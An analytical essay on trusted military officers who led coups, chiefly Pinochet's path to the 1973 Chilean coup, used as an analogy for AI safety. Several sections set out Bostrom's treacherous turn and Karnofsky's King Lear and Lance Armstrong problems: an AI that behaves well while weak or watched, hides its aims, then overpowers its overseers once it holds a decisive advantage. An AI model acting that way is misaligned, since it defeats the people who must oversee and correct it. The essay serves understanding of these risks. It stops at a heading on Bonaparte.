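# Loyal military officers who seized power, and what a record of good conduct under limited power predicts

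## What a coup is, and what a loyal career is supposed to show

When the Chilean coup began on 11 September 1973, President Salvador Allende still considered his army chief, General Augusto Pinochet, an ally and told those around him to call Pinochet, according to Inquirer News' *Pinochet and Allende* (2013). Pinochet was leading the coup, and he went on to rule Chile for 17 years. Rulers in other countries have also promoted officers because they seemed reliable, and some of those officers later seized power. These cases raise the question of whether good conduct under limited power predicts conduct under decisive power, meaning a position from which an attempt to take control would probably succeed and opponents could not easily reverse it. Most officers spend nearly their whole careers without decisive power, so their records show almost only how they behave without it. Researchers in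 AI safety ask a similar question about AI systems that behave well in every test their developers can run and may one day be able to override those developers.

### Coups and the officers who lead them

A coup is an illegal, open attempt by people inside the state, usually soldiers, to replace the sitting executive. This definition follows Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), which compared the definitions behind fourteen earlier datasets and chose one that separates coups from similar events. Police in Nepal who revolted against their officers over bad food rations staged a mutiny, because they never challenged the prime minister. The Tanzanian army that drove out the Ugandan ruler Idi Amin in 1979 came from outside the state. A Thai general who advised his prime minister to resign in 2008 broke no law. Powell and Thyne also exclude revolutions, which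 the masses carry out, and self-coups, in which a leader already in office takes powers the constitution denies him. They leave out plots and rumours too, partly because governments sometimes invent plots to justify repression. A coup need not be violent, and most are bloodless. Powell and Thyne count an attempt as successful if its leaders hold power for at least seven days.

Holding power for seven days is a much lower bar than having decisive power. A junta can meet it and fall in the second week, so a count of successful coups is a better measure of how often plotters took power than of how secure they were.

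*Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) covers only coups by officers of the regular armed forces and raises the threshold for success to ten days. It counts 477 attempts between 1950 and 2017, of which 229 succeeded, and classifies them by the leader's place in politics. An elite officer belongs to the political leadership, in a post such as defence minister, chief of staff, head of the army or of the presidential guard, or member of a ruling junta. A combat officer, whatever his rank, is a professional soldier outside that leadership. Two coups in Egypt show why rank alone doesn't decide the category. Colonel Nasser led the coup of 1952 as an outsider, and the paper classes it as a combat officer coup even though a general took part. In 1954 Nasser, still a colonel but now a member of the junta, moved against the same general, so the second coup counts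 as an elite one.

Elite officers succeeded in 76.4 percent of their attempts and combat officers in 29 percent. Niger has recently had an example of each. General Abdourahamane Tchiani commanded the presidential guard when he overthrew President Mohamed Bazoum in 2023. In August 2026 soldiers, apparently including junior officers and frontline troops, tried to overthrow Tchiani and failed after several hours of fighting in the capital. The coup scholar Salah Ben Hammou describes the failed attempt in allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026).

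The 76.4 percent covers only coups that elite officers chose to attempt, and an officer at the top can often wait for good odds. It doesn't measure how many elite officers ever try, which is the base rate a ruler would want to know before making an appointment. Still, it suggests that promotion into the political leadership moves an officer a good part of the way towards decisive power.

### How rulers judge reliability

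A ruler cannot observe an officer's intentions and has to judge them by signs. The usual ones are the officer's service record, an apparent lack of ambition, the word of someone the ruler already trusts, and personal ties.

A clean service record is strong evidence of loyalty only if disloyal officers would have trouble keeping one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one candidate in ten would seize power if he could, so the odds that a given candidate is loyal are nine to one. Suppose also that 95 percent of loyal officers reach the top without a blemish, but only 30 percent of impatient plotters do. A clean record is then about 3.2 times as likely from a loyal officer as from an impatient plotter, and this likelihood ratio raises the odds of loyalty to more than 28 to one. Now suppose the disloyal candidates are patient men who understand what promotion boards reward, and 90 percent of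 them keep their records clean. The ratio falls to 1.06, and the odds rise only from 9 to 9.5. Another ten years of good service would help very little, since a patient plotter would serve those years well too.

Lack of ambition is harder to judge. Pinochet had been a mediocre student, and the journalist Mónica González, quoted by Inquirer News, describes him as aloof, shrewd and aligned with nobody. An officer without a faction looks safe to a president surrounded by them, but he is free to join whichever one is winning. Some rulers look for modest talent instead, which limits what an officer could do but doesn't show what he might want. In *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, the political scientist Gehlbach describes a model in which dictators generally prefer a deputy who is neither too incompetent nor too able, and gives Stalin's lieutenant Vyacheslav Molotov as an example.

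Allende's daughter said that he believed in Pinochet to the end because General Carlos Prats, the previous army chief, had vouched for him. A colleague may well see more of an officer than a president does, and his recommendation is useful to that extent. But if the officer has behaved equally correctly with everyone, the colleague is describing the same good conduct that the president has already seen.

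A ruler who chooses officers for their personal ties relies more on their interests than on their character. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, note that rulers recruit from "communities of trust", groups that benefit from the existing order and would gain least from overturning it. Saddam Hussein, for example, drew heavily on his own Sunni Arab minority to staff Iraq's security services. A ruler can rely on such officers only as long as their interests favor the existing order.

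These signs would matter less if the ruler could keep untested officers in harmless posts. He cannot, because of the guardianship dilemma, which is that a force strong enough to protect a government is also strong enough to impose its will on it. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a general's competence and the resources under his command raise both his chance of beating an outside enemy and his chance of beating the ruler's own defences. The post that requires the most trust therefore also offers the best chance to betray it. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* adds a passive kind of disloyalty, in which the army declines to defend the ruler against an uprising.

 

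*Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (2022) argues that coups are not the main reason dictators fear a competent army. McMahon and Slantchev dispute the old logic on different grounds. A general who seizes power must then face the outside enemy himself, so a grave threat that both he and the ruler can see tends to keep him loyal. The danger comes when the general knows the threat is smaller than the ruler thinks.

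Rulers try to escape the dilemma by coup-proofing, which means making coups harder through measures such as promoting for loyalty or setting up rival forces. They also demote officers they fear. Milton Obote of Uganda reduced Idi Amin's role after coming to fear him, and Amin overthrew him in 1971. Such a demotion may come too late to stop a plotter, and it may also give a motive to an officer who had none.

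### Four explanations for a loyal officer's coup

Obote's difficulty shows why we can infer little about the years before a coup from the coup alone. At least four explanations are possible.

The first is concealed intent, in which the officer was disloyal all along and waited for his chance. He did behave well, but the ruler could learn nothing from that about what the officer would do later.

One explanation is changed circumstances, meaning that the officer was loyal until a crisis or a threat to his own post altered his choice. Albrecht and colleagues give two main reasons why elite officers plot. The first, to stop a political opening that would reduce the military leadership's influence, as in Thailand in 2006, fits this explanation. The second, to push out rivals and monopolise power, could apply to an officer who had always wanted such power or to one who came to want it in office.

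The third explanation, the acquired taste, is that holding power changed the officer's aims or his restraint. It is easy to misuse because this change could happen before or after the coup. A senior post can change an officer before he rebels, which could explain the coup. If ruling the country changes him afterwards, that might explain why he stays on, but not why he seized power. For example, Tchiani became transitional president in 2025 with a term running to at least 2030, but we can't infer from that alone what he wanted in 2023.

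The last explanation is pressure from colleagues. The officer joined or led the coup because other officers would have acted without him or against him. The political scientist Naunihal Singh uses similar reasoning in *Seizing Power* (2014). According to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, he treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each officer wants to do what the others are doing and so acts on his beliefs about them. Singh interviewed many officers who had lived through coup attempts in Ghana. According to Orbach's *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), most told him that their political beliefs had little to do with the side they took. They sided with the likely winner, out of self-interest and responsibility for their soldiers.

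This is good evidence about followers but weaker evidence about leaders, because somebody has to act before there is a side to join, and an officer looking back has some reason to present himself as apolitical. Orbach, a historian, also objects that seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana. He points to Japan in February 1936, when some undecided officers seemed ready to join a revolt by junior officers. Then the emperor ordered the army to put it down, and officers who regarded him as divine could no longer choose a side by judging who would win.

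The four explanations predict different traces, though a single officer may fit more than one of them.

| Explanation | Evidence in favour | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed intent | Plans or private statements that date from before the promotion or the crisis | The officer passed up an earlier chance that would probably have succeeded |
| Changed circumstances | A crisis or a threat of dismissal came shortly before his first step | His planning began before the crisis |
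| Changed by power | His private views and his conduct shifted gradually after promotion, with no outside event to account for it | He held the same aims before promotion |
| Pressure from colleagues | Others moved first, and he joined late or under threat | He recruited the others |

Which explanation fits an officer depends largely on when he committed to the coup, and people on every side have reasons to misstate the date. A general may claim after winning that he had planned for years to rescue the nation, but tell a judge that he was dragged in at the last minute. González holds that Pinochet joined the conspirators only 48 hours before the coup, while others put it earlier. Public statements of motive are the weakest evidence. Powell and Thyne consider the true motives of coup leaders almost impossible to evaluate, because nearly all of them talk of democracy and freedom. A letter or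 diary entry from the time, or testimony from someone who refused to join, is much stronger evidence.

Finding no early plans for a coup is only weak evidence that an officer was loyal, since a careful plotter would avoid writing them down. Turning down a chance to seize power is stronger evidence, provided the officer believed he could have succeeded. If he thought the plot was hopeless, he may have refused only out of prudence.

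### The treacherous turn and the King Lear problem

The best-known version of this question for AI is a story by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In the story, automated cars and weapons cause fewer accidents over the years as they become smarter, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. A research group then tests a far more general system in a closed environment. Its behaviour improves as its intelligence grows, so the researchers let it out. Bostrom calls what follows the treacherous turn, in which an AI system behaves well while it is weak, then acts against its overseers "without warning or provocation" once it is strong enough to win.

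According to *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, an agent gets more of what it wants by cooperating and trading with others until it reaches a level of capability above which it can get more by force. Its aims stay the same throughout, and it need not bear anyone ill will.

Of the four explanations for an officer's coup, only concealed intent strictly matches Bostrom's treacherous turn. An officer who rebels in a crisis, or because he is about to lose his post, is reacting to a provocation. An officer changed by power acts on aims he did not have as a junior officer, whereas Bostrom's AI acts on the values it had from the start. A general who joins a coup because his colleagues will go ahead without him may not want to rule. Pinochet and others like him are therefore examples of a treacherous turn only if the evidence shows that they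 were waiting for a chance to seize power.

Bostrom warns against too narrow a reading. An AI might even accept being shut down, or malfunction in some reassuring way, if that led its makers to put more trust in a successor with similar goals. He also describes a system whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. It gives helpful answers and earns money, without pretence, until it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would make the sponsor happier. If it is still too weak to get away with this, it may hide the idea until it has a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that any attempt to stop it would fail. The nearest military equivalent is an officer who always cared more for order than for the constitution, and served faithfully until he noticed that a coup would bring more order. He deceived nobody in his early career, and a search of his early papers would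 turn up no plan, though it might reveal his priorities.

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described a related worry, the King Lear problem, in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, published on Cold Takes. In Shakespeare's play, Lear divides his kingdom according to how well his daughters profess to love him. Two of them are affectionate while he is deciding and contemptuous once they have power. The problem is that how someone treats people who have power over them may not show how they will act when the positions are reversed. Developers can modify an AI system or shut it down while they are testing it, but systems like it may later be numerous and independent enough to prevent that. Regulators could find out whether a Volkswagen ran cleanly only in the laboratory by testing it on an ordinary road. Karnofsky sees no clean way to run an equivalent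 test on an AI system, because it would mean giving the system a real chance to take over.

His problem is broader than the treacherous turn. In one place he describes an AI that behaves well as a strategy to conceal its intent. In another he supposes that the AI really is well behaved while humans are in control, and asks whether it will stay that way when they no longer are. The second case can include an officer who swore his oath sincerely and broke it ten years later.

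Karnofsky distinguishes this from what he calls the Lance Armstrong problem, in which an AI is already misbehaving and hiding it. He names it after the cyclist who seemed unusually clean while running an elaborate doping operation. The military equivalent would be a general who is secretly meeting conspirators. An investigator might catch him because he has already done something wrong. An officer who is only waiting has done nothing yet, and one who will change his mind in a future crisis has nothing to hide.

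Karnofsky suggests that a robust solution to the Armstrong problem would help with the other problem, since people could ask AI systems they knew to be honest whether a given system would disempower humans if it had the chance. Among officers, guaranteed honest answers would expose concealed intent. They would help less with the other three explanations, because a sincere officer can be wrong about what he will do once he has an army's support.

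## Chile, 1970 to 1973: Schneider, Prats and Pinochet

Three generals who had risen through the same promotion system commanded the Chilean army in the three years before the coup. René Schneider refused to block Salvador Allende's inauguration in 1970, and gunmen killed him. Carlos Prats put down a revolt against Allende in June 1973 and resigned that August. Augusto Pinochet took over on Prats's recommendation and led the coup nineteen days later. All three seemed loyal when they took command, so their cases allow an unusually close comparison between an officer who seized power and two who refused to.

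### Schneider and Prats

Allende, a socialist, came first in the presidential election of September 1970 by only about 40,000 votes, and Congress still had to choose between him and the runner-up. On 6 September the heads of the armed services met at the home of the air force commander, Carlos Guerraty, to discuss a coup that would keep him out. They considered flying the outgoing president, Eduardo Frei, abroad, naming a junta and calling a new election. According to the *Central Intelligence Agency Intelligence Information Cable* (1970), most of them thought something should be done, but Schneider opposed a coup, and Prats, then chief of the national defence staff, "kept strangely quiet". The CIA had this account at second hand at best, because Guerraty told it to a senator who backed the runner-up. If the account is accurate, the others at the meeting had some reason to doubt Prats, who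 went on to defend Allende's government for nearly three years.

President Nixon ordered the CIA on 15 September 1970 to stop Allende from taking office. The Church Committee, which later investigated US intelligence agencies for the Senate, counted 21 contacts between the CIA and senior Chilean military and police officers from 5 to 20 October. In its November report on the operation, the CIA (1970) named the Chilean military's apolitical, constitutional habits as the obstacle. Plotters backed by the CIA shot Schneider in October, according to the National Security Archive's *Chilean Military “Pretty Incompetent Bunch,” Kissinger Told President*, and he died in hospital. Allende took office anyway, and Prats succeeded Schneider.

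Many of the officers Prats now commanded were only conditionally loyal. In March 1972 General Alfredo Canales, the director of military instruction, told a fellow officer that he was preparing a coup for April or May, to begin if Allende overstepped the constitution. Canales reckoned that 80 percent of the armed forces would then support him. The informant for *Central Intelligence Agency Intelligence Information Cable* (1972) thought the figure was probably right. Prats reportedly tried to force Canales to retire.

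Other generals made a similar case more politely. Óscar Bonilla argued at meetings that the armed forces must respect the constitution and make others respect it too. Prats answered that soldiers who tried this would have to set the constitution aside, and he warned of civil war. According to the historian Timmermann's *Golpes tangencial y frontal* (2005), the generals who took Prats's side included Joaquín Lagos, Orlando Urbina and Pinochet.

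On 29 June 1973 Lieutenant Colonel Roberto Souper led his tank battalion against La Moneda, the presidential palace. Prats put the revolt down, and the leaders of all three services stayed loyal. According to CIA reports cited in *CHILE'S COUP at 50* (Kornbluh, 2023), plotters picked 7 July for another attempt and then postponed it, partly because Prats stood in the way. By late July the CIA's Santiago station thought only kidnapping or murder would remove him, and it expected the memory of Schneider to make the plotters hesitate.

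Prats's opponents did not need violence to remove him. In August 1973 about 300 women, most of them officers' wives and four of them married to serving generals, demonstrated outside his house. He resigned soon afterwards, as one contributor recounts in *Chile*, a collection of articles sympathetic to the coup. On 25 August the US Defense Intelligence Agency reported that his departure had removed "the main factor mitigating against a coup".

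Schneider and Prats faced a somewhat different choice from Pinochet's. In 1970 Schneider could expect most of the army to follow him in refusing a coup. Generals who planned the 1973 coup later said that his legacy was too strong to break before the congressional elections of March 1973. By August of that year Prats had lost the support of his own generals. He could still refuse, but only by resigning, which opened the post to Pinochet.

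If plotters can remove a commander who refuses to support a coup, they can try again with his successor. Suppose each commander has an 80 percent chance of refusing (an invented figure), regardless of what the others did. The chance that three in a row refuse is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. A president could therefore be right about most of his generals and still face roughly even odds of ending up with one who gives way. In Chile the pressure on the commander was much greater in 1973 than in 1970, which would have made those odds worse.

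### Why Prats and Allende trusted Pinochet

Pinochet, born in Valparaíso in 1915, entered the military academy after it rejected him twice. He taught at the army's War Academy, served on a military mission to Ecuador in the 1950s, and by September 1970 held a command at Iquique in the north. In early 1972 he became chief of the army staff, which made him Prats's deputy, and he twice ran the army while Prats was away. He said in 1989 that he had expected to retire and write military history.

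As deputy, Pinochet behaved correctly even when other senior officers did not. After the tank revolt, a committee of fifteen generals and admirals began to meet, officially to discuss national security, though several of its members were already plotting. At the first meeting, on 30 June, Admiral Patricio Carvajal invited Pinochet to speak as the senior man present. Pinochet replied that the rules forbade them to talk about politics, though they could talk about the economy. This account comes from Nicanor Díaz Estrada, an air force general in the plot, whom Timmermann quotes. Pinochet then told his army colleagues to stay away from the second meeting. When they said Prats had approved it, he let them attend, provided they neither spoke nor voted. Several members later explained that they had kept him out because he took offence when anyone criticised Prats. Other generals remembered him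 saying repeatedly that a coup would be madness and start a civil war.

Prats wrote in his memoirs that he let the committee continue because a ban would have driven its members to meet in secret. He relied on Pinochet, "in whom I placed all my trust", to report any disloyal talk, so the government's information about the plotters came partly from the man whose loyalty mattered most.

Pinochet also worked hard at his friendships with Allende's ministers. Orlando Letelier, who became defence minister on 28 August, recalled that Pinochet made a show of loyalty to the president and of friendship with Prats. The wife of José Tohá, an earlier defence minister, thought Pinochet was keener on Allende than ever after his promotion. Letelier privately found him servile, and compared him to a barber who keeps brushing a customer's coat until he gets his tip. A disloyal officer could flatter ministers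 as easily as a loyal one, so Allende's ministers could learn very little about Pinochet from his flattery.

Supporters of a coup, like Allende, thought Pinochet was loyal. At a meeting of civilian and military plotters in July, someone asked who would lead the army, given that Prats, Pinochet and the rest of the high command were against them. A CIA source reported that the plotters wanted Manuel Torres, the third-ranking general, to replace Prats, and didn't consider Pinochet suitable. Pinochet's cousin Mónica Madariaga, who wanted a coup, was surprised to find him in the junta.

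Allende still trusted Pinochet on the morning of the coup, calling him "one of us", according to the AFP report in Inquirer News. The journalist Carlos Jorquera, who was with Allende that morning, remembered him asking what had become of "poor Pinochet" and assuming that the rebels had taken the general prisoner.

### The dispute over when he joined

In the older account, Pinochet wavered and joined the plot only on the afternoon of Sunday 9 September. Writers with very different politics have accepted this, including Allende's adviser Joan Garcés and Pinochet's biographer Gonzalo Vial. In *Ni tan pronto ni tan tarde* (2021), the historian Téllez Lúgaro argues from declassified US documents and Chilean memoirs that Pinochet had joined by the first week of September, and possibly by 20 August, three days before his appointment. Timmermann had already considered some of the same evidence and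 rejected the August date.

Pinochet's own account is the least useful. In *El Día Decisivo*, published under his name in 1979, he claims that he began turning the army's internal security plans into plans for a takeover in 1972, and that he meant to act on 14 September 1973. Prats remembered ordering him to update the security plans as a precaution against subversion from any side. Generals who worked on them denied any secret purpose, and the officers who did plan the coup pointed out that Pinochet could never name anyone who had shared his plan. His story is also hard to believe because he writes that one disobedient garrison could have started a civil war, yet claims he meant to act with the army alone, without telling the navy or the air force.

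Timmermann points out that Pinochet's staff prepared the book while the regime was working on the constitution of 1980 and wanted to raise him above the rest of the junta. Téllez Lúgaro finds the opposite bias in *Camino recorrido*, another of Pinochet's memoirs, which he thinks portrays Pinochet as a reluctant soldier whose colleagues pushed him into action. Pinochet could benefit from either story, so neither is strong evidence of when he decided to act.

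The earliest independent evidence dates from February 1973, when Colonel Gerald Sills, the intelligence chief of the US Southern Command in Panama, asked Pinochet when he meant to act. Pinochet replied that the armed forces would not move until people went into the streets to ask for it, and that if they moved too soon everyone would unite against them. The US ambassador, Nathaniel Davis, recorded the exchange in a 1986 book. Téllez Lúgaro takes Pinochet's reply as proof that he was already working out how much popular support a coup would need.

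It suggests that Pinochet had thought about the question, and a strictly constitutional officer would have refused to discuss it with a foreign intelligence chief. But Pinochet gave no plan or date, and he may have been putting off an indiscreet visitor. If Canales was even roughly right about his 80 percent, many Chilean officers would have given a similar answer.

On the night of 20 August, Carvajal, who was coordinating the plot, sent a coded message to another admiral, Ismael Huerta. He wrote that Pinochet was "decided", in a line marked with three crosses, and that the army would go along if the navy or the air force confined its troops to barracks. Huerta kept the paper and described it in his 1988 memoirs. He added that, according to Carvajal, Pinochet had told Carvajal in a lift at the defence ministry that there was only one solution.

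The note was written at the time, but it gives Carvajal's opinion of Pinochet, and Carvajal was recruiting for the conspiracy, so he had good reason to exaggerate who had already joined. Sergio Huidobro, another admiral in the plot, remembered Carvajal describing a weaker promise, that the army would stay in its barracks and not act against the others.

Pinochet's actions over the following week are hard to reconcile with full membership in the plot. When he took command he was furious about the insult to Prats, and he told his generals in a raised voice that only generals' blood would wash it away. He then asked all the army's generals for their resignations, so that he could get rid of those whose wives had joined the protest. Three refused, including Sergio Arellano, one of the main army plotters. On 26 August about a hundred officers shut themselves inside the Military School in support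 of the generals. The plotters considered bringing the coup forward to 29 August, because they couldn't carry it out once those generals had gone.

Pinochet gave way on 27 August. He handed back the resignations and told the high command that he accepted the possibility of military intervention if it became necessary. Two days later he visited Prats and said he would put off the retirements until October. Timmermann argues that an officer already in the plot would neither have threatened its leading generals nor faced Prats so easily. The visit is weak evidence, since a good liar could have managed it, but the threat nearly wrecked the conspiracy. If Pinochet was pretending, he took a very large risk with a coup he wanted to succeed.

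Two US reports describe Pinochet at about this time. The CIA heard that on 24 August, the day he formally received his commission as commander, he boasted in private that the army planned to "wipe out" the MIR, an armed movement to the left of Allende's coalition. Téllez Lúgaro counts this as evidence of the plot, but a commander who meant to keep Allende in office could have said the same. Another informant, who had spoken to Pinochet in late August, found him resigned to overthrowing the government eventually and "frightened" of a massacre. According to this informant, he would act only if there was no other option, an overwhelming majority demanded it and the political parties asked him to. Téllez Lúgaro believes this was a performance, but it seems more likely that Pinochet had stopped ruling out a coup and still hoped to avoid one.

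The plan dates from 1 and 2 September. A coordinating team from the three services presented it to the commanders of the army and the air force and to Admiral José Toribio Merino, who approved it. They set the coup for 10 September and chose Pinochet to head the group, with authority to decide the hour. If this is right, the older account is wrong by a week.

The source, though, is a CIA review of the plot. Téllez Lúgaro dates the review to 8 September in a footnote and to 16 September in his appendix. It refers to the "former" president and to operations after the coup, so its author cannot have finished it before 11 September. By then Pinochet headed the junta, and an informant on the winning side had good reason to describe him as the leader from the start. Kornbluh gives the same account of the meetings but relies on the same review, so he doesn't independently confirm it. In *Pinochet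 in Power*, a chapter of his book *The Pinochet File*, he calls Pinochet the last general to join the plot.

The cables of 7 September are the strongest evidence for the early date because they were written before the coup. The US embassy reported that Carvajal, Pinochet and the air force commander, Gustavo Leigh, had met that afternoon and agreed to move at 8 a.m. on Monday 10 September, whatever Allende did. A CIA cable of the same day describes a conversation in which Pinochet and Leigh agreed on that date. The coup came on the 11th. Someone inventing a story afterwards would probably have used the correct date, so the error suggests that the informants knew of a real plan that later changed.

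They may still have overstated Pinochet's part in it. Censors blacked out the informants' names, and one person could be the source of both reports. On 8 September the CIA reported only that Pinochet had said the army would not oppose the navy. Chilean testimony also conflicts with a firm agreement on the 7th. That day a group of plotters, including Arellano, met at the Military School and debated whether to tell Pinochet at all. One of them, the police general Arturo Yovane, recalled that nobody there yet knew Pinochet's position. On the 8th Leigh told Díaz Estrada that the coup would be on Monday "if Pinochet accepts", and otherwise on Tuesday.

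Pinochet meanwhile assured Allende of his loyalty by telephone on the 7th and wrote Prats an affectionate letter, placing himself "unconditionally" at Prats's service. Timmermann finds the letter hard to reconcile with the view that Pinochet was pretending throughout, since he already had the post and no longer needed Prats's favour. But the letter could also have been an easy way to keep Prats from suspecting him.

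By most accounts, Arellano went to see Pinochet on the night of the 8th and told him that the generals could lead the army into the coup or watch most unit commanders join the other services without them. Pinochet hit the arm of his chair, shouted that he was no Marxist, and promised to call Leigh, but didn't. This scene is in doubt, because Díaz Estrada says Arellano later admitted that he hadn't dared to speak to Pinochet that night.

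Leigh went to Pinochet's house the next afternoon, during a birthday party for Pinochet's daughter, and told him that the others would go ahead even if they had to act alone. Pinochet answered that they could die for this. Huidobro then arrived with a note in which Admiral Merino set the date as Tuesday the 11th and told Pinochet to use all his forces in Santiago from the first moment. Pinochet looked for the stamp he wanted beside his signature, then signed. Téllez Lúgaro argues that because Merino didn't explain the plan, Pinochet must have known it already and was only agreeing to a new date. Timmermann thinks Merino was still giving Pinochet basic details that he should already have had. In 1979 Leigh, the main witness, described Pinochet as calm, but in another account he described him as speculating and wavering.

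The two historians disagree less than they seem to, because much of their argument is about what counts as joining the coup. Timmermann thinks Carvajal had told Pinochet by about 4 to 6 September that a coup was coming, without giving details, and that Pinochet committed himself fully on the 8th or 9th. Pinochet may have told Carvajal in August that he wouldn't oppose a coup, which would explain the note. By the first week of September he very probably knew that the navy would act and had agreed that the army would not interfere. The evidence that he had promised before 7 September to lead a coup comes mainly from a review written after he had won.

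The distinction made little difference to Allende. Without the army, he had no force that could stop the other services, so a commander who promised only to stand aside was leaving him undefended.

### The navy's timetable

The navy pushed hardest for the coup and influenced its timing more than anything Pinochet decided. Its officers were the most conservative in the armed forces, according to the article in *Chile*. In early July some of them found signs of a left-wing plan for a mutiny, and by 7 August the navy had arrested more than 400 sailors. The article presents this as the reason the navy decided to intervene. But its author wanted to justify the coup, and admits that a frightened prisoner may have invented the story that Allende was involved.

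Merino also had a personal motive, since he wanted the post of Admiral Raúl Montero, the navy's constitutionalist commander. On 7 September Allende refused to give it to him before the 11th, and the same day the US embassy reported that the admirals were now debating only whether to act on the 8th, 9th or 10th. Pinochet therefore had to choose between joining the revolt, standing aside and fighting it. Fighting it might have split the army, and he had said for months that he feared civil war most.

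### The four explanations tested

The February conversation and the August note are both evidence that Pinochet concealed his intent, but neither shows that he sought promotion in order to overthrow Allende. Vial found that nobody close to him, including his wife, remembered any hint of such a plan before September. He also stayed out of the tank revolt, but this is weak evidence against a plan, because all three service chiefs opposed the revolt and only a few units took part, so a patient plotter would have stayed out too. His attempt to dismiss the plotters after his appointment is stronger evidence, because he could easily have kept them. Even if the August date is right, the known plotting covers only about three weeks of a decades-long career, which isn't enough to make him a clear case of a treacherous turn.

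Garcés offers a related explanation that doesn't require a secret plan. He thinks Pinochet was an opportunist who always joined whichever side looked stronger. For nearly three weeks Pinochet had warned ministers that a revolt could break out at any moment, but on 10 September he told Letelier that the army was calm. Garcés reasons that if Pinochet had been deceiving them all along, he could have been just as reassuring in August. An opportunist would have served Allende properly, and without pretense, for as long as the government seemed likely to survive. Allende would have found it hard to tell him from a loyal officer or a patient plotter.

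Changed circumstances account for the timing, but they explain Pinochet's decision to join the coup less well. A truckers' strike paralysed the country throughout August, and on the 22nd the lower house of Congress declared that the government was acting unconstitutionally. Pinochet's talk in late August of waiting for the public and the parties to ask him fits an officer whom the crisis was gradually persuading. But Prats lived through the same crisis and didn't join the coup. On the morning of 9 September, by Garcés's account, Allende told Pinochet and Urbina that he would call a plebiscite. Pinochet said that this changed the whole situation and would make it possible to settle the conflict with Congress, but he signed Merino's note that afternoon. If the political deadlock was what troubled him, the plebiscite offer should at least have slowed him down.

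Pinochet had commanded the army for only nineteen days before the coup, so holding power can hardly explain why he joined it. It better explains what he did next. The junta had intended to rotate its presidency, and Pinochet told reporters that the others would take their turns. "I am not an ambitious man," he said. By June 1974 he had pressed them into naming him Supreme Chief of the Nation, and in December he became President of the Republic. Power may have changed his aims in those months, or let him pursue aims he already had.

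Pinochet's brutality appeared too early to be the result of a gradual change. During the coup he joked over the radio that the plane offered to take Allende abroad would go down in flight. In October he sent Arellano to the northern provinces, where his squad killed 68 political prisoners in four days. *Pinochet in Power* describes the protest of General Joaquín Lagos, who commanded one of those regions and, like Pinochet, had once sided with Prats in the argument about the constitution. Lagos called the killings a "monstrous and cowardly crime", and within a few months he had to retire.

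Pressure from colleagues is the best-supported explanation for why Pinochet joined the coup. Officers forced him to back down in August, and by most accounts Arellano and Leigh told him in September that they would act with or without him. Both men later had reasons to play down his role, and Leigh broke with him, so their accounts need corroboration. Pinochet's own actions provide some. Several days before the coup, he sent his family to the army's mountain school at Portillo, near the Argentine border. On September 11 he reached his command post at 7:40, though by one account the others had expected him at 6:00. He said he had stopped to look at his sleeping grandchildren. General Bonilla had orders to take over if Pinochet didn't come.

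Once Pinochet had committed to the coup, he acted like a willing participant. On 10 September he arranged for Urbina, his friend and a supporter of Allende, to be in the south when it began. Colleagues seem to have brought Pinochet in, but their pressure doesn't explain why he took control so quickly. It had also failed to bring in Prats, who resigned. Most likely, Pinochet's loyalty had depended for some time on the government looking able to survive, and by September he no longer thought it could.

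### What Allende could have seen in time

Allende's side identified plotters. On the evening of 7 September, Socialist leaders agreed to ask Allende to retire Arellano, Bonilla, Merino, Huidobro, Carvajal and Leigh. Pinochet wasn't on the list. The list correctly named men who had talked, as Canales had in 1972, but it could not include Pinochet because most of the plotters themselves were still unsure of him.

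Foreign intelligence agencies were no clearer about the coup plans. By 7 September, US agencies had 10 September as the date of the coup, but Nixon's daily briefing for 11 September said that the Chilean officers "may still lack an effectively coordinated plan", according to the National Security Archive (2023).

Carlos Altamirano, the Socialist leader, later said his party had information that Pinochet was loyal neither to Prats nor to the constitution. In the last weeks Allende and his coalition began to share such doubts, but these doubts rested on small, subjective signs reported by people who worked near the commanders. On 8 September Prats said he felt someone was winning Pinochet over, and named Carvajal. But at lunch with Allende that day, he still said he believed Pinochet was loyal. He expected the plotting generals to push Pinochet aside.

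The best available test of Pinochet's loyalty was whether he would retire the generals who had humiliated Prats. According to Garcés, he had promised to do so when Allende appointed him. He had much to lose by retiring them, so doing it would have been far better evidence of loyalty than his professions of friendship. He tried, gave up within days and asked for more time. Both a disloyal commander and a loyal one whose officers were close to mutiny would have delayed in this way, so the delay alone didn't show whether he was loyal. It did show that he couldn't control the army on the president's behalf. He might not have been able to stop a coup even if he had tried, though he could help one succeed by doing nothing.

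Allende could have dismissed the plotters himself or replaced Pinochet, but either step might have started the revolt he was trying to prevent, and any successor would have commanded the same officers. On 7 September Letelier told Prats that if Pinochet was loyal, the generals could force him out as they had forced out Prats. If he wasn't, he was working out which side was larger and would join it. Prats didn't dispute this very strongly, but he still believed that Pinochet was loyal. On 10 September Pinochet told Letelier that he would soon ask Bonilla and Arellano to retire.

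## Napoleon in 1799, compared with Washington in 1783

Hardly anyone who knew Pinochet before September 1973 expected him to lead a coup, but French politicians could see Napoleon Bonaparte's ambition at least two years before he overthrew their government in November 1799. They kept giving him armies anyway. Historians often contrast Bonaparte with George Washington, who commanded the American army through eight years of war and resigned his commission in December 1783. In *The Indispensable Man*, Martin attributes the difference to character. He argues that Washington believed deeply in American liberty and would not seize power for himself, as leaders "of the Cromwellian or Napoleonic stripe" did. Martin may be right, but Washington probably also had a much worse chance of ruling by force than Bonaparte did, which makes his refusal weaker evidence of restraint.

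### Bonaparte's commands, 1795 to 1799

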